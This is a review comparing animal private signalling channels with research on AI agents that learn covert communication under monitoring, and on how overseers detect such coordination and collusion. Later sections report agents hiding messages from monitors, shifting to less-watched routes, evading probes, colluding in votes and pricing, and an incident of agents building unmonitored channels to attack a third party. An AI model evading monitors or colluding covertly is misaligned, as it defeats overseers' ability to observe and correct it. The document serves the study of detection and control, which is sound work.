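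Cummings, Rosenthal and Ryan (2003), in *A private ultraviolet channel in visual communication*, tested both the intended receiver, a female fish, and the predator, a tetra. According to Science News' *Secret Signal*, they put a female in a tank with a male visible at each end and placed a filter in front of one male to block ultraviolet light. The unfiltered male was twice as likely to attract her. Tetras tested in the same tank with the same males paid no extra attention to the unfiltered one, because the lens of a tetra's eye blocks ultraviolet light.

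Cummings and colleagues also compared swordtail species and found that males reflected more ultraviolet where tetras were more common. Male *Xiphophorus malinche*, which live with few tetras, reflect little ultraviolet, and ultraviolet plays no part in their courtship. If ultraviolet marks were attractive and had no drawbacks, this species should have them too. Stoddard, who studies electric fish, suggested in Science News that eyes sensitive to ultraviolet may see less well at long distances. With a drawback like this, ultraviolet signals would be worth having only where predators made visible ones dangerous, which fits the comparison. However, comparing living species can't rule out other habitat differences that affect ultraviolet signals.

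Ultraviolet signals are private only if predators can't see them. Songbirds' main predators are often birds of prey, which can see ultraviolet, as Stevens and Cuthill (2007) point out in *Hidden Messages*. This weakens the earlier idea that songbirds might use it as a private channel because most mammals that hunt them probably can't see it. The evidence for a private channel is better for damselfish on coral reefs, since most predatory reef fish lack the necessary visual pigment, according to *Short‐wavelength‐sensitive 1 (SWS1) opsin gene duplications and parallel visual pigment tuning*. A test like the one with the tetras would be stronger evidence than the pigments in predators' eyes.

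Electric fish have a private channel based on frequency. South American knifefish produce weak electric pulses to sense nearby objects in dark water and to communicate with each other. Stoddard's *Electric Signals & Electric Fish* describes two types of sense organ that can detect these pulses. Catfish hunt with very sensitive organs that respond to low frequencies, roughly 1 to 100 Hz. Knifefish have a second type, tuned to the higher frequencies of their own pulses. A knifefish can therefore become less conspicuous to catfish by shifting its signal to higher frequencies. *The diversity and evolution of electric organs in Neotropical knifefishes* explains that it does this by adding a phase in which the current flows the opposite way, which can raise the frequency beyond the range of some predators.

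Laboratory tests have confirmed that signals with low-frequency energy attract both catfish and electric eels, which eat many knifefish. Males of a few species produce such signals anyway, presumably because females like them. Like the túngara frog's loud call, these signals seem to be a risk that some males take to mate.

High frequencies are probably less private from electric eels than from catfish. Electric eels belong to the same order as knifefish, and fish in this order generally have the high-frequency sense organs too. Knifefish also behave as if they need another defence against eels. The University of Central Florida's *What electric eels and knifefish reveal about the science of stealth* (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed six recorders along 150 metres of an Amazonian stream for 27 nights. When an eel's signals appeared, some knifefish fled and others stopped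 producing pulses for several seconds. A knifefish loses its electric sense when it stops, so it would have little reason to do so if eels couldn't detect the pulses.

There is also little evidence about how much protection the higher frequencies provide in the wild. *Two new species and a new subgenus of toothed Brachyhypopomus electric knifefishes* compares one species whose pulse has a single phase, and therefore more low-frequency energy, with a close relative whose pulse has two. In both species, more than 60% of the fish had regrown part of their tails after an attack. If the second phase prevented most attacks, the species that has it should have fewer injuries. But nobody knows what bit these fish or how many of the attackers can sense electric fields, and the injury figures leave out fish that were killed. Stoddard has also proposed that the single-phase pulse may deter predators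 by resembling an electric eel's, so each species could be protected in a different way.

### What would prove that a channel is private

The conditions for attributing an agent's covert signal to monitoring also apply to private channels. The receiver must respond, the enemy must respond less or not at all, and the sender must use the channel because of the enemy. The swordtails come closest to meeting all three conditions.

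The second condition is harder to test than it seems. Bernal and colleagues distinguish experiments that offer an eavesdropper one signal, which show whether it responds at all, from experiments that offer two versions, which show whether it prefers one. The tetras could see both males they were offered and showed no preference, so ultraviolet doesn't make a male more attractive to them, but they can still see him. An animal may also ignore a signal it can sense. Kangaroo rat drumming attracted hungry snakes but not recently fed ones, so an experimenter who tested only fed snakes might have concluded that drumming was safe.

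To test the third condition, experimenters have to change the enemy and see whether the signal changes. Science News describes a 1980s experiment in which researchers stocked artificial streams of guppies with either dangerous or less dangerous predators. Over 14 generations, guppies living with the dangerous predators became duller, while bright gold spots became common among the others. This shows that predators can make a visual signal less conspicuous within a few years, but not that the guppies moved to a channel the predators couldn't see. A similar experiment with swordtails could test that directly. If swordtails use ultraviolet because of tetras, their ultraviolet marks should become stronger over the generations in streams with tetras and weaker in streams without them, while females in both continue to respond.

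Even a channel that passed all these tests would be private only from the enemies in the experiment. Bernal and Page (2022), in *Tactics of evasion*, a review of how animals avoid eavesdroppers, conclude that no sensory modality is completely safe, because eavesdroppers are everywhere and differ widely in what they can sense. Their clearest example is vibration. Biologists used to assume that vibrations were safe because they travel such short distances, but according to Bernal and colleagues, almost all animals can sense them, and the risk is much higher than people thought. One parasitoid finds stink bugs by their mating vibrations and lays its eggs in the bugs' eggs. The katydid that shakes its plant escapes the bats, but spiders are very sensitive to vibration, and researchers found spiders that prey on katydids on about one in 25 of the plants where it roosts.

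## What do reinforcement learning agents do when their messages are watched or penalised?

Researchers can train two copies of the same pair of software agents, monitor the messages of only one pair, and compare what the two pairs learn. Biologists can rarely make the equivalent comparison, which would mean adding a predator, waiting for a signal to change, and then starting again from the same population without the predator. However, most experiments with software agents and observers have tested whether agents can learn to hide a message when hiding it is part of their goal.

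### The usual experiment

A sender knows something that a receiver needs, such as which of four answers is correct. The sender sends a message, the receiver chooses an answer, and the two share a reward if the answer is right. An observer reads the same message and also tries to work out the answer. If the observer succeeds, the pair loses reward.

Researchers fix the task, the available messages and what each agent can see, then train the sender and receiver. They often give the pair a key, a random number that the observer never sees, because otherwise the observer could learn any code as easily as the receiver. The observer may stay fixed, learn alongside the pair, or start learning after the pair has finished training. Against a fixed observer, the pair only has to find one weakness. An observer that learns afterwards is a harder test, because the pair can no longer change its code in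 response.

Suppose the pair earns 1 when the receiver is right and loses 1 when the observer is right. An open message earns 1 − 1 = 0. Silence also earns 0 on average, because the receiver and the observer each guess correctly a quarter of the time. A message that only the receiver understands earns 1 − ¼ = ¾ on average. Only covert signalling earns more than 0, so this design directly rewards secrecy.

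An experiment on whether monitoring selects for covert signals has to penalise messages that a monitor can read, while leaving the agents other responses that might earn reward, such as continuing to communicate openly or falling silent.

### When secrecy is the goal

The best-known early experiment is by Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*. They trained three neural networks: a sender, a receiver and an observer. The sender had to transmit 16 random bits, and it shared a 16-bit key with the receiver. The pair's training minimised

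receiver's error + ((8 − observer's error) / 8)²

with both errors measured in bits. The second term is zero when the observer gets eight bits wrong, which is what it would achieve by guessing. The researchers didn't push its error any higher, because an observer that got every bit wrong could become perfect by reversing its answers.

The training method calculated how a small change to the sender would affect both errors. This is not reinforcement learning, and it gives the sender much more guidance than a single reward after each message would. In one successful run, the pair first learned to communicate, and the observer gradually learned to understand them too. The observer's error began to rise again after about 10,000 training steps, and by about 15,000 the pair had nearly reached its goals.

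Even with this guidance, six of the 20 pairs never met the targets for the receiver's accuracy and the observer's error. For each of the other 14, the researchers retrained the observer from scratch five times. The best retrained observer for each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, which was always better than guessing. Ten of the 20 pairs succeeded by the researchers' somewhat arbitrary standard, which required the observer to get at least six bits wrong and the receiver almost none. Most runs failed in a harder version, where the sender had only a public key that the observer could also see. The pair often seemed to have a secret code, but a retrained observer could then read it nearly as well as the receiver.

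*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) turned this experiment into a reinforcement learning task called covert communication. It compared two training methods. In one, each agent learned only from its own observations. In the other, during training, the part of each agent that evaluates actions also used the other agents' observations and actions. The receiver outperformed the observer with both methods, but only the second brought the observer's accuracy close to chance.

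Later work on the same task suggests that secrecy depends on which side learns faster. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) introduced a correction that helps agents adapt when others change their behaviour. The pair did better when only they had the correction and worse when only the observer had it. In *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), pairs trained with two of the methods did well at first but lost reward as the observer improved. A pair that looks covert partway through training may therefore be only temporarily ahead of the observer.

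Reward alone can also fail to produce a covert code. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, used reward to train pairs on a task of this type, and no covert code emerged in any of five runs. In four runs, neither the receiver nor the observer did better than chance. In the fifth, both read every message perfectly. When the researchers instead trained the networks on examples of a working code, all five learned one, so the networks were able to represent such a code.

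Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, rewarded secrecy without any observer present. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid towards one of two goals, and its training maximised

average reward + β × I

Here I is the mutual information between the agent's goal and its actions in a given position, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from those actions. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal and a negative β for hiding it. If I is zero, no observer, however capable, can do better than chance at guessing the goal from these actions, which is a stricter kind of secrecy than defeating one particular monitor.

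After training, the researchers froze this agent and trained a second one that had to infer the goal by watching it. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first had learned to hide its intentions than when it had learned to share them. When β was zero, the results fell in between, closer to those for sharing, and the first agent's behaviour varied at random from run to run. In a second game, hiding meant taking a longer route and giving up some reward. Agents rewarded for hiding took the longer route in about half of the training runs, while those without that incentive always took the shortest one.

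In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) studied agents that had to invent their own language. A speaker had to describe something to a listener without giving information to an adversary. The speaker and listener could learn to signal covertly if they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Training with the adversary also led to languages with fewer messages, each with more possible meanings. Secrecy was again part of the task, but the same two conditions might matter when it is not.

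### When opponents overhear

An eavesdropper in nature harms the sender by using the signal, not by deducting points for a readable one. Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021) set up a similar situation in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each of two predators had to chase a particular prey, but only its teammate knew which one. The teammate could send it one number. In some runs the prey also heard this number and could learn from it which predator was after them. The predators' rewards were negative, so a figure closer to zero is better.

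| Condition | Average reward | Average of the best reward in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Each predator sees its own target | −51 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64 | −17.6 |
| No messages | −120 | −43.6 |
| Messages the prey can hear | −129 | −24.0 |

When the prey could listen, the predators' average reward fell to about what they earned without messages. The difference between −120 and −129 is small compared with the variation in the results. The predators still learned a working code and kept using it, rather than going silent or becoming covert. At their best, they did much better than predators that couldn't communicate.

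The predators could hardly have developed a covert code, because they shared no secret and the prey could learn what the number meant as easily as a teammate could. Training may also have favoured open messages, because it adjusted each sender directly according to how its message affected its teammate's learning, while the harm done by the prey appeared only in later rewards.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) gives weaker evidence that being overheard can make silence worthwhile. Its simulated creatures competed in groups to collect bricks and could tell teammates where bricks were. When rivals couldn't overhear, groups that used more of these location signals tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.11. When rivals could overhear, groups that signalled more tended to score slightly lower, but the correlation of −0.17 did not reach the 95% confidence level. This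 result also only compares groups, so it doesn't show that any group learned to stop signalling.

### A penalty for being hard to predict

*Beyond Reward Suppression*, published in March 2026 by Liu, who also co-wrote the November study that failed to train secret codes from reward, directly tested penalties on agents' messages. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One agent saw an image of a digit and sent a message built from 32 symbols. Cooperation earned a higher reward when the digit was even. An observer learned to predict the second agent's action from the message, and Liu measured transparency by the observer's accuracy.

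The penalty depended on a score:

score = joint reward / (observer's accuracy + 0.1)

The agents lost reward when a smoothed version of this score rose above a threshold. This is almost the reverse of the sellers' fine, because Liu's agents were penalised when they did well and the observer could not predict them. A pair could lower its score by making its messages easier to read, so if the penalty worked, it should have selected against covert signals.

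The average joint reward was 9.04 with a fixed monitor and 9.01 without one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.35). Elsewhere the paper describes a significant reduction, which contradicts these figures. Liu concludes that the agents adapted to the monitor without losing reward. But they may have had little to adapt to, because at a joint reward of 9, the score exceeds the fixed threshold of 12 only if the observer's accuracy drops below 65%. In the run Liu reports in detail, accuracy averaged 86%. Liu gives accuracy only for monitored runs, so it's unclear from the results whether monitoring made the messages more or less readable.

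Strict penalties reduced the joint reward to 5.5. Liu gives 3 as an example of a threshold that is too strict. At a reward of 9, even perfectly predictable messages would score about 8, well above that threshold, so agents could avoid the penalty only by earning much less. This explains the drop in reward without assuming that the agents became more or less secretive.

Liu's alternative replaced the single observer with three drawn at random each round from a changing pool of eight. It also adjusted the thresholds and, when the score rose too high, scrambled the agents' symbols and reset part of their learning process. The joint reward stayed at 9.0. In the detailed run, the observers' average accuracy rose from 86% to 94%, and the number of rounds with accuracy below 50% fell from 75 to 14 out of 1,000. Across all five runs, cases of accuracy below 10% fell less, from 45 to 31.

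Part of this improvement may come from the measurement, because the fixed condition used one observer while the alternative averaged three, and an average of three is less likely to fall very low. The alternative also changed several things at once, and Liu notes that separating their effects would take further experiments. The most common symbol sequences were always followed by cooperation, which Liu interprets as forced transparency. But if the second agent nearly always cooperated, an observer could be right without learning anything from the message. Liu's account of the rewards also seems incomplete, because the payoffs as described would average at most 8 if even and odd digits were equally common, but the reported average is 9.

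Liu points out that low accuracy can mislead too. In an easy task, agents may need only a few symbols to coordinate, and an observer may fail to predict their actions even though they are hiding nothing. Suppose the two sellers can both see what season it is and have learned which price suits each season. They could send the same greeting every day, and an observer who saw only the greeting would predict their prices badly. Liu suggests checking whether the agents use symbols in a stable way, since a pair trying to avoid the monitor might keep changing how they use them. But a covert code could also be stable, so altering the messages would be a better test.

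### Turning on a monitor during training

In November 2026, Liu and Xia ran the closest experiment so far to the comparison this question requires. A sender had to tell a receiver which of four answers was correct, using one of eight messages. The pair received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The sender could use a main route, which delivered 98% of messages with no deduction, or a side route, which delivered 84% and subtracted 0.08 from the reward. The sender and receiver also shared a key that the monitor couldn't see. This made a covert code possible, but the reward included no term for using one.

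The pairs first learned without a monitor for 2,000 updates. The researchers then copied each pair into five versions, applied a different condition to each version, and trained all five for another 4,000 updates. They did this with 20 starting pairs and repeated the experiment with 20 more. Before monitoring began, 39 of the 40 pairs had learned a code that met the researchers' standard.

A fixed monitor inspected 90% of messages on the main route and 5% on the side route, and fined the pair 0.80 for every message it inspected. Another monitor kept learning to work out the answer from the messages, and fined the pair only when its guess was right and it was reasonably confident. This monitor inspected mainly the main route in one condition and both routes equally in another. In the last condition, the pair was fined for correct answers instead of for messages. Each table cell gives the result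 for the first 20 pairs and then for the second 20.

| Condition | Messages on the side route | Receiver's accuracy | Accuracy lost when messages are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14%, 14% | 99%, 97% | 68, 63 points |
| Fixed monitor, mainly on the main route | 80%, 70% | 91%, 91% | 60, 57 points |
| Learning monitor, mainly on the main route | 84%, 71% | 91%, 91% | 59, 56 points |
| Learning monitor, both routes | 27%, 26% | 98%, 99% | 63, 60 points |
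| Fine for correct answers | 0%, 0% | 19%, 14% | −6, −11 points |

When the monitor mostly watched the main route, the pairs moved most of their messages to the side route. The receiver still relied on the messages, since its accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers swapped them between rounds (last column). The side route fits the definition of a private channel because it delivered 84% of messages to the receiver while the learning monitor inspected at most 15%. An identical copy of each pair continued without a monitor and mostly stayed on the main route, which shows that monitoring caused the move.

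The payoff model predicts this result. Without a message, the receiver is right a quarter of the time. A perfect code adds about 0.74 to the average reward on the main route and 0.55 on the side route after the side route's extra deduction, so the side route keeps 75% of the main route's benefit. Under the fixed monitor, it had about 6% of the main route's risk. After average fines, a message adds almost nothing on the main route and about 0.51 on the side route.

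The switch was also easy to learn, because the pairs were already sending 14% of their messages by the side route and receivers had already learned how to respond to them. The researchers had provided that route, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would discover one on their own. The choice of route also carried some information, so the agents weren't just moving the same messages elsewhere. This was true without a monitor too, so it was not a response to monitoring.

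### Why no covert code appeared

When the learning monitor watched both routes equally, the pairs kept communicating openly. The monitor could work out the answer from about 98% of the messages it inspected, and the receiver's accuracy stayed just as high. Liu and Xia had decided in advance to count a code as covert only if the receiver was right at least 80% of the time, the monitor was right at most 50% of the time, and there was evidence that the code depended on the shared key. None of the 40 pairs met this standard.

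Continuing to communicate openly made some sense, because the fine was barely large enough to make silence as good as signalling. This monitor inspected between 65% and 95% of messages, so the average fine was between about 0.50 and 0.73. A pair that communicated openly would keep between 0.25 and 0.48 of its reward, and a receiver that guessed would earn 0.25.

But a covert code would have been far better than either. If the monitor had been no better than chance, it would rarely have been confident enough to fine anyone, and the pair could have kept nearly all of its 0.98. These pairs had a key and a large incentive to use it, but they didn't find a covert code, probably because of the start-up problem from the payoff model. A pair that changes codes loses reward until the receiver learns the new one.

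More training might have changed the outcome, as it did for Yu and colleagues. Liu and Xia's pairs exchanged about 2 million messages after monitoring began. Abadi and Andersen's successful pair needed roughly 60 million examples even with more direct guidance, although its 16-bit messages made the task harder. The null result applies only to one small type of learner trained for a short period. Agents that already share a language might find a code more easily.

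Larger fines can stop communication when agents can't switch to a less-watched route. In a separate game, Liu and Xia gave the sender some initial help to learn a code, then raised the fine from 0 to 8. When only one route was monitored, almost all messages moved to the other, and the pair succeeded as often as before. When both were monitored, the success rate fell by 49 percentage points, and the messages' contribution to it fell by the same amount. A further test using delays recorded on a real computer network did not meet the researchers' criteria, and they don't claim that their results apply to working systems.

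### Charging for every message

An overseer can also penalise every message, whether or not a monitor can read it. Liu and Xia gave 20 new pairs the option of silence and then imposed a penalty of 1.10 per message. A correct answer earned only 1, so no message was worth sending. Senders transmitted something in 5% of rounds, compared with 73% in copies of the same pairs without the penalty. Eighteen pairs became silent. The other two still sent messages about half the time, and their receivers still responded to the messages, so the result failed the researchers' own test for complete suppression.

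*MUTE* (2026) introduces a way to train agents to send fewer messages. It also shows that agents keep sending messages when they have no incentive to stop. Their communication rate stayed near 100% even when they had the option of an empty message. Adding a direct penalty lowered the rate but removed messages less selectively than the new method. When a team shares a delayed reward, it is hard to work out from that reward which messages were unnecessary.

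Penalising every message gives agents no reason to make messages harder to read, because readable and unreadable messages receive the same penalty. This holds only if the penalty covers every way of communicating. The penalty also applies to useful messages, so an overseer who wants agents to work together on legitimate tasks may not be able to use it.

The last condition of Liu and Xia's main experiment penalised successful coordination. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1 but brought a penalty of 1.10, so the pairs did better by being wrong. Their accuracy fell to 19% and 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The pairs were still communicating to some extent, since shuffling both messages and routes changed 10% of the receivers' answers in the first batch and 21% in the second. An overseer who looked only at the pairs' success might have concluded that the messages no longer had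 any effect.

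## Can an overseer detect covert coordination, and collusion that needs no messages?

Liu and Xia could shuffle their agents' messages and compare each pair of agents with an identical unmonitored pair, but an overseer of deployed agents usually has only a log of what they sent and did. The overseer can test this log in several ways, but each test misses some kinds of coordination and flags some innocent behaviour.

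### What an overseer can test

In the pricing example, the overseer can check whether the sellers' messages look unusual, perhaps by having a language model read them. It can check whether a seller's messages carry information about that seller's situation, such as the price it is about to set. If it can rerun the agents, it can change a message and see whether the other seller sets a different price. It can also ignore the messages and check whether the two earn more than independent sellers could.

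If coordinating messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, no test of their text alone can do better than chance, because any rule would flag both kinds equally often.

### Sending information and acting on it

A message can carry information that nobody uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. A table set the rewards for every combination of actions. When the table was the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When it changed every round, each agent's messages predicted its own next action. But changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of games with two actions per agent, 98% of games with four and 99.9% of games with eight.

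The messages were redundant because both agents could see the table. A network trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without the agent's message as with it.

An overseer reading a log can also miss communication that does take place. Suppose one seller always announces whether it will price high or low. Its partner matches the announcement when demand is strong and does the opposite when demand is weak. If demand is strong half the time and weak half the time, the partner prices high half the time after either announcement. The log then shows no overall correlation between the announcements and the partner's prices, even though the partner uses every message.

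To avoid this problem, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* recommends changing the message while keeping everything else in that situation the same. The influence of the message is then

Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

where p(a, m) is the probability of message m together with response a, and the sum covers all messages and responses. It is zero if the response doesn't depend on the message. Simply deleting the message is a worse test, because a network can fail on an input it never met in training even if the message contained nothing useful.

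### Comparing a partner with an outsider

Influence alone doesn't prove covert signalling either. If a seller mentions that it is running out of stock, any competitor might raise its own price. To account for this, Denamganaï rewords the message and compares the partner's reaction with an outsider's.

The test took place in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all run on the language model DeepSeek v4-flash, over ten trading hours. In some markets, two sellers had a private code that depended on wording. Denamganaï ran the partner's model several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one. The outsider was the same model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions and notes. For each listener, the effect of the rewording is

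D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that chose action a with the original and the reworded message. The possible actions were to lower, hold, raise or withdraw the asking price. D is 0 if rewording changes nothing, and 1 if the listener never does the same thing after both versions. The final score is the partner's D minus the outsider's, after a correction for random variation.

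With the code, the score was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was close to zero when nobody colluded and when the two sellers shared a reward but had no code. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the score was −0.10, and the upper end of the interval was zero. The outsider responded slightly to the stated intention, but rewording kept the meaning the same, so it created no gap.

Each score is an average over 40 decisions from ten markets. The test clearly separates these conditions, but the study doesn't report how often the test would catch an individual pair or wrongly flag one.

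Denamganaï counted the markets flagged by a monitor that read only messages, run on Claude Haiku 5.5. When it read one colluding seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged six of the ten markets with the code alone and nine of the ten without collusion. Sellers in the markets without collusion talked openly about minimum prices, which might sometimes count as open coordination, so some of those nine flags may have been correct. But the monitor could not identify the pair with the code.

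The rewording test misses information carried by a message's meaning, because the paraphrase preserves it. It also relies on the agents not expecting to be tested. If the agents learned a code in training and both run on the same network, an outsider copied from that network may be able to read it too, which would shrink the gap. The overseer would then need an outsider trained separately.

### Agents with different owners

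An overseer can replay a decision only if it can run the partner's model, which a company whose agents trade on a shared platform may not allow. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for such cases. In the planned tests, agents from different companies bid for contracts, review each other's submissions or check code. The monitor has access to some of their messages, their use of software tools and the timing of their actions, but to nothing inside their models.

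The detector combines several measurements. One estimates whether an agent's output is statistically related to outcomes such as who wins a contract. Another shuffles the agents' identities, which should make little difference if honest agents are interchangeable, but a private arrangement between two particular agents would stand out. The detector also looks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. Ghanem uses honest runs to set the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm, and plans to test the detector against agents that keep adapting to it.

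Ghanem labels all the result figures in the paper as placeholders, so the detector has no measured detection or false alarm rate yet. The paper does prove a limit that applies to any detector using the same records:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding records, a measure of how much they differ statistically. If ε is 0.005 and the overseer accepts a 1% false alarm rate, no test can catch more than 6% of colluders.

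Small differences add up, though. With 100 independent records of this kind, ε rises to 0.5 and the limit to 51%. If the overseer sees only a quarter of those records, the limit falls to 26%. Longer records therefore help, provided the overseer can link them to the same agents. Agents that exchange more covert information usually make their messages more unusual, but Ghanem notes that they may need only one to three bits per round to signal which of a few bidders should win.

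### Reading the agents' internal states

An overseer that runs the agents itself can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a network computes internally as it writes. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees of four language-model agents. In some committees, two members had instructions to steer the vote secretly. The researchers tested the probes on tasks not used in training.

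In one task, a card game in which an agent covertly signalled to its partner, the best method separated every colluding run from every honest one. On the other tasks, which included sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. These tasks had only 36 honest runs, so even with no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could have been as high as 8%.

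In these committees, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to collude, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by running 2,500 committee discussions, some with agents that were told to collude but refused. A probe trained in the earlier way gave a random colluder a higher score than a random refuser 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

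Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It detected 86% of attempted collusion with a 1% false alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction from the agents' input, its score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to join detected only 45% of attempted collusion, but its score without the instruction was 0.73, so the agents' internal states contain some information about their decision.

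The study also shows why a detector should be tested before the outcome is known. After the vote, simply checking for votes for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest committees almost perfectly. Before the vote, there were no votes to check. Two language models that read the discussion before the vote caught 10% and 25% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued publicly for the colluders' option, although most of these attempts failed.

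Agents may also behave differently if they know about the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about it and told the colluders to evade it, one version's detection rate fell from 87% to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of it. However, the colluders had not been trained against the probe.

There is less evidence about unprompted collusion. Rose and colleagues made pairs of agents responsible for approving each other's work, but a fault in the system prevented them from checking it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance at identifying these rounds, and the best scored 0.73. Agents put the coordination into words in only two of the 229 rounds. However, some may have approved the work out of poor judgement, which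 would also explain why they didn't mention coordinating.

Probes do have the advantage that the overseer doesn't need to know every channel the agents use. Rose and colleagues cite a recent incident in which agents in restricted test environments created unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party. A monitor that read only the intended channels would have missed those messages.

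### How many alerts would be right?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if collusion is rare. Suppose an overseer monitors 1,000 pairs of agents, of which 10 collude. Its detector catches 90% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones, so it flags 9 colluding pairs and about 50 innocent ones. Only about 15% of its alerts are correct. If the overseer fined every flagged pair, about 85% of the fines would fall on innocent pairs.

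The next table applies the same calculation to detectors with measured rates, again assuming that 1% of groups collude.

| Detector | Colluders caught | False alarms | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading all sellers' messages (Denamganaï) | 60% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Two language models reading committee discussions (Mohsin and Rahman) | 10%, 25% | 1% | 9%, 20% |
| Probe on unfamiliar tasks (Rose and colleagues) | 38% | 1% | 28% |
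| Probe trained on agents' free choices (Mohsin and Rahman) | 45% | 1% | 31% |
| Probe trained with refusers (Mohsin and Rahman) | 86% | 1% | 46% |

The first row uses only ten markets of each kind. The last row probably overstates how well the probe would detect agents that learn to collude from reward, because it mostly picks up an instruction that those agents would never have received.

A second test can remove many of the false alerts. If the overseer checks the 58 or 59 flagged pairs with another detector that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, about 8 colluding pairs and 2 or 3 innocent ones remain, so about 77% of the final alerts are right. But if both detectors are language models reading the same talk about minimum prices, they would probably make the same mistake. It would be better to replay the flagged pairs' decisions with reworded messages, a test that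 would take too much computing to run on every pair.

### Auditing what cooperative agents achieve

The overseer can also look for the effects of coordination on outcomes. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of language-model agents that had to schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. Each setting had a formula for the reward, so the researchers could calculate how much reward an agent would have received by acting differently.

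An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The researchers measured a coalition's advantage as

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

If the other agents could each have earned 0.3 more and the coalition's members only 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.2. For comparison, a language model read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

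With each of 19 models, the researchers gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with teams that had only a public channel. The coalition's advantage rose for 11 models, but the message rating rose by a point or more for only two. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models. The two measures were not closely related in either case. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then acted normally, so a test of messages alone would raise false alarms.

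The results for the 11 models are weak evidence that agents collude without being asked to. If the private channel had no effect, random variation would still make the advantage rise for about half of the models. The channel also gave the two agents more chances to communicate, so they may have coordinated better without colluding. In one example, an agent used the channel to suggest that the two avoid doing the same task. The method also requires the overseer to know which agents might form a coalition and what a good result would look like, which is often unclear outside a designed task.

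### High prices without messages

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each seller earns 10 a day while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 a day from then on. Let δ (delta) be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

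10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57. Sellers that care at least this much about future profits have no reason to undercut.

This calculation doesn't include a fine for messages, so even a perfect monitor and an enormous fine wouldn't change the sellers' reasons for keeping prices high. Sellers no longer need to talk once they have found a high price, but the fine could still make that price harder to reach, since talking lets them agree on one instead of finding it by trial and error.

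The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that learning agents will reach them. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiments are a classic demonstration that learning agents can. Their agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much profit each price will bring over time and updates the estimates from experience. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), such agents can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

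Researchers have questioned how far this result applies to real markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that agents of this type often need long training and that competitors may exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, whereas real companies use different models, instructions and information. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies have only two sellers, and that theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more.

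However, some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of German petrol stations in areas with two competing firms. Profit margins rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests the increase came from how the two programs interacted, since a program that was better at setting prices should have helped a firm that adopted it alone.

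Language models don't need the long training, because a company can have one set prices by giving it written instructions. Fish and colleagues found that such agents could also keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested them in a more competitive market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In that market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, so competition should push prices down almost to cost.

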